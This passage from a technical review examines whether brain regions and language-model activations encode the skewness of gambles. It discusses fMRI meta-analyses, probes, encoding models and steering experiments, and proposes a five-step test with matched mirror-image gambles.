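Wu, Sacchet and Knutson (2012), in *Toward an Affective Neuroscience Account of Financial Risk Taking*, combined the published results by testing whether the reported peaks of activity fell closer together than chance would predict. For skewness they had only four comparisons from three studies, and two of the four came from the same participants in Symmonds and colleagues' experiment. The peaks converged only in the left ventral striatum and not in the insula, even though all three studies had reported activity there.

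The striatal site was not specific to skewness either. The same analysis found a site for variance 2 millimetres away and one for the mean about 6 millimetres away, and this method can't distinguish sites that close together. An area that responds when a gamble offers a large win would appear in all three analyses, because a higher mean, a higher variance and positive skewness usually come with a larger maximum payoff.

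Wu, Sacchet and Knutson propose that gambles arouse feelings such as excitement and anxiety, which then influence choice. They also propose that the brain circuits involved may be especially sensitive to the best and worst possible outcomes and give less weight to probability. If so, the activity is a response to extreme payoffs, and it correlates with skewness only when the gambles link skewness to those payoffs.

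### Comparing whole theories on brain data

In *Testing models at the neural level*, Williams, Burke and colleagues (2021) asked which theory of value best explains the activity in each brain region. They scanned 27 people who made 180 choices between gambles and compared expected utility, prospect theory and a model that adds up terms for mean, variance and skewness.

Choices alone could hardly separate prospect theory from the moment model. Prospect theory predicted 74% of choices correctly and the moment model 72%, and the two made the same prediction on 87% of trials, though a formal comparison still favoured prospect theory. Williams and colleagues then found brain regions whose activity followed value under all three theories and tested which theory fitted each region best.

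| Region | Best-fitting theory | Probability that it is the most common of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Mean, variance and skewness | 0.96 |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Mean, variance and skewness | 0.96 |
| Striatum | Prospect theory | 1.00 |
| Parietal cortex | Prospect theory | 0.98 |
| Insula | Undecided | – |

The probabilities compare only these three theories. Williams and colleagues point out that the best of the three may not describe the process that produced the data.

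The prefrontal results support the moment model as a whole but do not show that its skewness term was needed. The comparison did not include a model with only the mean and variance, so the variance term could explain the better fit. There was also little support for the moment model in the two areas where earlier studies had most often reported skewness. Prospect theory fitted the striatum better than the moment model did, and no theory was clearly best in the insula.

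The gambles also limit the result because, apart from a few sure amounts, every option had two outcomes, so its skewness depended only on the probability of the higher payoff. The moment model therefore gives a 10% chance of 50 points the same skewness, 2.67, as a 10% chance of 5 points. Prospect theory uses the same probability to change the weight on the payoff, so the effect of the weighting grows with the amount. Comparing the models can show which use of probability better fits a region's activity, but it cannot show that the region responds to skewness separately from probability.

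All of these recordings combine the activity of many neurons. Williams and colleagues cite evidence that single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, respond separately to the mean and the variance of rewards. They write that it is not yet known whether single neurons also encode skewness.

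## Testing for a skewness code in a neural network

Artificial neural networks are easier to study than brains in some ways, because a researcher can record every unit, show the network any number of gambles, and change its activity directly to see whether its choices change. But poorly matched gambles are just as misleading as they are in brain-scanning studies. Also, with language models, the prompt states every payoff and probability, so the model's activity may contain everything needed to calculate skewness even if the model never calculates it.

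### Probes and encoding models

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers often use the activations at the last token of the prompt. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) treat these activations as a compact summary of the text before that token.

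A probe is a simple model that predicts a property of the gamble from the network's activations. If h is the list of activations, a linear probe predicts skewness as w·h + b, where the weights w and constant b are fitted to a set of training gambles. The weights define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the predicted skewness. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) explains that researchers keep probes simple so that the probes detect what the activations contain instead of learning the task themselves.

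An encoding model predicts an activation from properties of the gamble. The simplest one for skewness predicts the activation as a + c × skewness, with a and c fitted to the data. A common measure of its success is R², the share of the activation's variance that the model explains.

Probes for skewness and for the best payoff can both succeed on the same activations, because a long list of numbers can encode both. Encoding models are better suited to testing rival explanations, because they are compared on how well they explain the same activity.

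A linear probe can find skewness in a network that only stores the prompt. If all the gambles use the same payoffs and have the same mean and variance, skewness is a linear function of the probabilities. For example, for the payoffs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities p₁ to p₅ and a mean of 0, skewness is proportional to −8p₁ − p₂ + p₄ + 8p₅. Any network whose activations copy the stated probabilities would therefore pass the probe test.

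*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) argues that probing all the activations tends to show that a quantity is present but not its role in the computation. It first reduces the activations to the few directions along which they vary most. A researcher looking for a skewness code could fit encoding models to those directions.

### The test in five steps

1. Show the network many gambles and their mirror images, matched on loss probability and extreme payoffs as well as mean, variance and kurtosis. Vary the wording and the order of the payoffs.
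2. Fit a separate encoding model for each candidate property: skewness, loss probability, best payoff, worst payoff and median.
3. Compare how much variance each model explains on its own, using gambles that played no part in the fitting.
4. Without refitting the models, test them on a family of gambles with a different construction.
5. Change the activations along the candidate direction and check whether choices change as they do when skewness changes.

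Step 1 needs more than one matched pair, because the two prompts in a pair contain different numbers and the network may respond to the numbers themselves. The researcher can create as many pairs as needed by shifting and rescaling the payoffs. The five-outcome pair's low skewness of ±0.49 is also less of a problem than with human participants, because the researcher can easily run thousands of extra prompts.

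In step 3, the researcher should keep closely related prompts together when splitting the data for fitting and testing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* does this with activations from the same chain of reasoning because they are strongly correlated. Here, the related prompts are the different wordings, rescaled copies and mirror image of each gamble.

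A researcher with a large set of unmatched gambles can use a control from *Fresh in memory* (2025), which studies whether activations reveal the order in which a model learned things. The paper trains one probe on a subset balanced on rival statistics and another on a random subset of the same size. If the balanced probe is less accurate than the random one, the difference is not due to having less data.

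### What the rival codes predict

The table lists five imaginary units, each following one property exactly. The middle column gives the share of the variance in each unit's response that an encoding model for skewness would explain on the four-gamble set from earlier. The last column gives the unit's response to the positively skewed gamble in the five-outcome pair minus its response to the mirror image.

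| What the unit follows | Variance explained by skewness, four-gamble set | Difference, five-outcome pair |
|---|---|---|
| Skewness | 100% | +0.98 |
| Best payoff | 96% | 0 |
| Worst payoff | 96% | 0 |
| Median | 36% | −1 |
| Loss probability | 0.1% | 0 |

On the four-gamble set, a unit that encodes the best payoff responds almost exactly like one that encodes skewness. If noise made up 10% of its variance, a best-payoff model would explain 90% of the variance and a skewness model 87%. The five-outcome pair distinguishes the two codes, because both gambles have a best payoff of 7 and a best-payoff unit responds equally to them.

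A median code would still respond to the five-outcome pair. (Half the probability lies on each side of a gap in each gamble, so the table uses the middle of the gap, −0.5 or 0.5, as the median.) Gamble A from the four-gamble set can distinguish a median code from a skewness code. It has positive skewness but a median above its mean, so only the median unit's response would change direction.

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* provides a suitable second family of lotteries for step 4. In its right-skewed lotteries, the probability roughly halves from each payoff to the next larger one. One such lottery with four outcomes pays 3 less than its mean with probability 50%, 1 less with 25%, and 3 more or 11 more with 12.5% each. Its skewness is 1.62, so the skewness difference between it and its mirror image is 3.24, which is 3.3 times the difference in the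 five-outcome pair.

A unit proportional to skewness should therefore show a difference 3.3 times as large. If the unit instead followed the chance of losing 6 or more, which the five-outcome pair leaves unmatched, its difference would be only 1.4 times as large, because that chance differs by 12.5 percentage points instead of 9 once the new lotteries are rescaled to the same variance.

### Expected utility as a rival

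A network that computes the expected utility of each gamble could also respond to skewness, and no amount of matching would prevent this. Expanding the third central moment gives

Skewness = (E[x³] − 3μσ² − μ³) / σ³

Among gambles with the same mean and variance, skewness is a linear function of E[x³], the average cubed payoff. E[x³] is also the expected utility of someone whose utility function is x³. On these gambles, a unit that computes this expected utility would therefore be indistinguishable from one that encodes skewness.

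Other curved utility functions produce a similar response. For a smooth function u, the expected utilities of a gamble and its mirror image differ by about u‴(μ)μ₃/3, plus terms in the fifth and higher odd moments. A quadratic function is curved but gives no difference, because its third and higher derivatives are zero.

For example, if every payoff in the five-outcome pair is raised by 10 and utility is the square root of the payoff, expected utility is 3.120 for the positively skewed gamble and 3.112 for its mirror image. The gambles are then worth sure amounts of 9.73 and 9.68. The difference is small, but a researcher could detect it in a network with little noise. To check whether a unit follows expected utility, the researcher can compare its responses to skewness and to the mean. Such a unit should respond to a reversal of skewness about as much as to adding 0.05 to every payoff, and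 far more strongly to ordinary changes in the mean.

There is some evidence that language models represent utility. *Utility Engineering* (2025) trained linear probes to predict how much a model values different outcomes, and these predicted preferences better in larger models. The evidence on the curvature of utility is mixed. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many utility functions to the choices of six models. The best-fitting functions predicted between 60% and 94% of choices, depending on the model, and were often not concave. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), choices largely followed expected value, yet prospect theory fitted best for eight of nine models.

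Newer models may have less curved utility functions. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models an even chance of 20 tokens (here a game currency) or nothing. Full-size GPT models valued this gamble at 7.57 tokens in the GPT-4.1 generation and 9.49 by GPT-5.6, and the paper counts the latter as risk-neutral. If utility is linear, expected utility depends only on the mean, so it is the same for all matched gambles. But gambles with even odds cannot establish that utility is linear. An S-shaped function that is symmetric around 10 would also make this gamble worth 10, and its expected utility would vary with skewness.

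A researcher can test the expected-utility explanation by no longer matching the gambles' means and variances. For example, a low coin flip pays −1 or 1, a high one pays 9 or 11, and the researcher combines them in two ways.

| Gamble | Mean | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low flip | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| High flip | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% chance of the low flip, 10% of the high flip | 1 | 10 | +2.28 |
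| 10% chance of the low flip, 90% of the high flip | 9 | 10 | −2.28 |

The expected utility of a combination is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts. As long as utility rises with money, a unit whose response rises steadily with expected utility must therefore respond to both combinations at levels between its responses to the two flips. The same is true of a unit that follows value under cumulative prospect theory, because both combinations are clearly better than the low flip and worse than the high one.

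A skewness code would respond equally to the two flips, more strongly to the first combination, and less strongly to the second. A variance code would respond more strongly to both combinations. A unit with an irregular response to value could still produce the skewness pattern, so the researcher should repeat the test with the flips at other distances and starting points.

### Changing the activations

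A direction that passes the first four steps may still have no effect on what the network does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against treating a probe's ability to read a quantity as evidence that the quantity controls behaviour. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) makes the same distinction and uses activation patching to test whether the network uses the quantity. This method replaces activations from one prompt with those from another and checks whether the output changes. A researcher could patch activations from a positively skewed gamble into a prompt that contains its mirror image.

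A researcher can instead steer the model by adding a multiple of the candidate direction to its activations. If the model chooses a gamble over a sure amount more often as the gamble becomes positively skewed, adding the direction while the model processes a symmetric gamble should make it choose that gamble more often, and subtracting the direction should make it do so less often. Random directions of the same length should do neither. If the model's choices ignore skewness, the researcher needs another output to steer, such as the model's answer when asked which gamble has the longer winning tail.

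In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the realization effect, in which people take different risks after a paper loss than after a settled one. They computed the average difference between activations for settled and unsettled outcomes across 756 pairs of prompts, in one layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B. The resulting direction correctly ordered 91% of the pairs in a separate validation set, but it did not reliably change the model's choices.

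Across all prompts, bets tended to be larger when the signal along this direction was stronger. An increase of one standard deviation in the signal predicted a bet 84 Swiss francs higher, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. After controlling for features of the prompts, such as their subject and the amounts involved, the figure fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, the difference in signal correlated only 0.07 with the difference in bets.

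Walsh and Barkett's steering raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs at every strength, even when they reversed the direction, and the median change was always zero. If the direction had controlled betting, reversing it should have reversed the effect. They tested only one layer and changed only the last token, so the signal could still affect betting in ways this intervention missed.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* tested a direction computed from the difference in activations between a model's boldest and most cautious bets, after adjusting for its remaining balance and the round of the game. Adding the direction at six consecutive layers raised the share of its balance that the model bet, and removing it lowered that share by 0.037 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.052 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Changing only one layer did not affect the bets. A direction taken from a readout of betting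 aggression had no more effect than random directions. The six layers were chosen because steering worked best there, so the paper may overestimate the effect.

Steering experiments need random directions as a comparison. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), steering hazard-related concepts corrected some errors, but steering random concepts did so about equally often (p = 0.84).

### What existing studies tested

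No published study appears to test directly for a skewness code in a language model's activations. The closest work is by Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*. They gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers to continue and sampled 100 predictions of the next number. Probes then recovered the mean, median and several quantiles of those predictions from the activations.

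Quantiles carry information about asymmetry, but this does not test for a skewness code. The distribution is the model's own forecast, not a gamble in the prompt, and the probes were small neural networks that could do some of the calculation. The highest quantile was 97.5%, so the quantiles would miss a jackpot as rare as the one in Baumann's lottery ticket.

Some networks could make skewness easy to decode even if no single unit represents it. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes networks that learn many expectiles of future reward. An expectile is like a mean that gives different weights to payoffs above and below it. For a gamble that pays 10 with 20% probability and nothing otherwise, the 25%, 50% and 75% expectiles are 0.77, 2 and 4.29. Adding the outer two and subtracting twice the middle one gives +1.05, and the same calculation for the gamble's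 mirror image gives −1.05. A linear probe could therefore distinguish the two gambles, even though each unit follows only one expectile.

Most studies of risk in language models have other aims, and their gambles could not isolate skewness. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for a direction that controls risk-taking. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) fitted prospect theory to models' choices. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured the risk aversion of twelve models.

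| Study | Risky options | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Varying chances of $0, $50 and $100 | Fixed by the mean and variance |
| *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* | 50% chance of 1.8 times the stake, 25% of 3.6 times, 10% of 9 times | 0, 1.15, 2.67 |
| Mikaelson and colleagues | Two equally likely payoffs | Always 0 |
| Fan and colleagues | 50% chance of 10 to 180 tokens | Always 0 |
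| *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (one series) | 10% chance of $68 to $1,700, otherwise $5 | Always 2.67 |
| Buchanan and Foster | Mean and standard deviation only | Not stated |

Zhu and colleagues' gambles all use the same three payoffs, so a gamble's mean and variance determine its probabilities and therefore its skewness. If payoffs are measured in units of $50 above or below $50, a gamble with mean m and variance v has skewness m(1 − m² − 3v)/v^1.5. Every gamble with a mean of $50 is symmetric, whatever its variance. So no analysis of these gambles could separate a response to skewness from a response to some combination of mean and variance.

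This does not undermine Zhu and colleagues' main finding. They used regression to find a direction in Gemma-2-9B's activations that predicted its preferences among these gambles, then showed that steering along it made the model take more or fewer risks in four new choices. The new gambles have skewness of −1.5, +4.1, +1.5 and −4.1. If steering had only made the model favor positive skewness, it should have raised risk-taking in two of the choices and lowered it in the other two, and these effects would have tended to cancel in the average they used to measure steering.

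In the gambling-addiction paper, prompting models to set a goal raised the share of riskiest choices from 26–32% to 38–42%. As noted earlier, a shift among the paper's three options need not reflect a preference about variance. The paper's slot-machine results avoid this ambiguity because the machine has a 30% chance of paying three times the bet, whatever the bet's size. Betting more therefore raises the variance but leaves skewness at 0.87 and loss probability at 70%.

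Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models are closer to risk-neutral in gambles with even odds. They acknowledge that rare, extreme payoffs may matter more for safety and need separate tests.

Fan and colleagues showed that steering can change when Llama-3.3-70B chooses an even-odds gamble over a sure 50 tokens. Without steering, the model switched to the gamble at a prize of around 125 tokens. Boosting two risk-related features lowered the switching point to around 65 to 75 tokens. Their separate linear probe, trained to distinguish trials where the model chose the gamble from trials where it chose the sure amount, is harder to interpret. Only the prize varied between the lottery trials, so the probe may have detected the size of the prize instead of an attitude to risk.

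In the series from *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, raising the prize changes the mean, variance and best payoff but not the skewness. The alternative is always a 30% chance of $40 and a 70% chance of $10, which has a skewness of 0.87. A preference for skewness could therefore affect the prize at which a model switches, but so could overweighting the 10% chance of winning it.

Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models were risk-averse when they saw only an expected return and a standard deviation. This is evidence about how models respond to a stated standard deviation. Positively skewed, symmetric and negatively skewed returns can all have the same expected return and standard deviation, so we cannot tell from the experiment which of these, if any, a model assumed.
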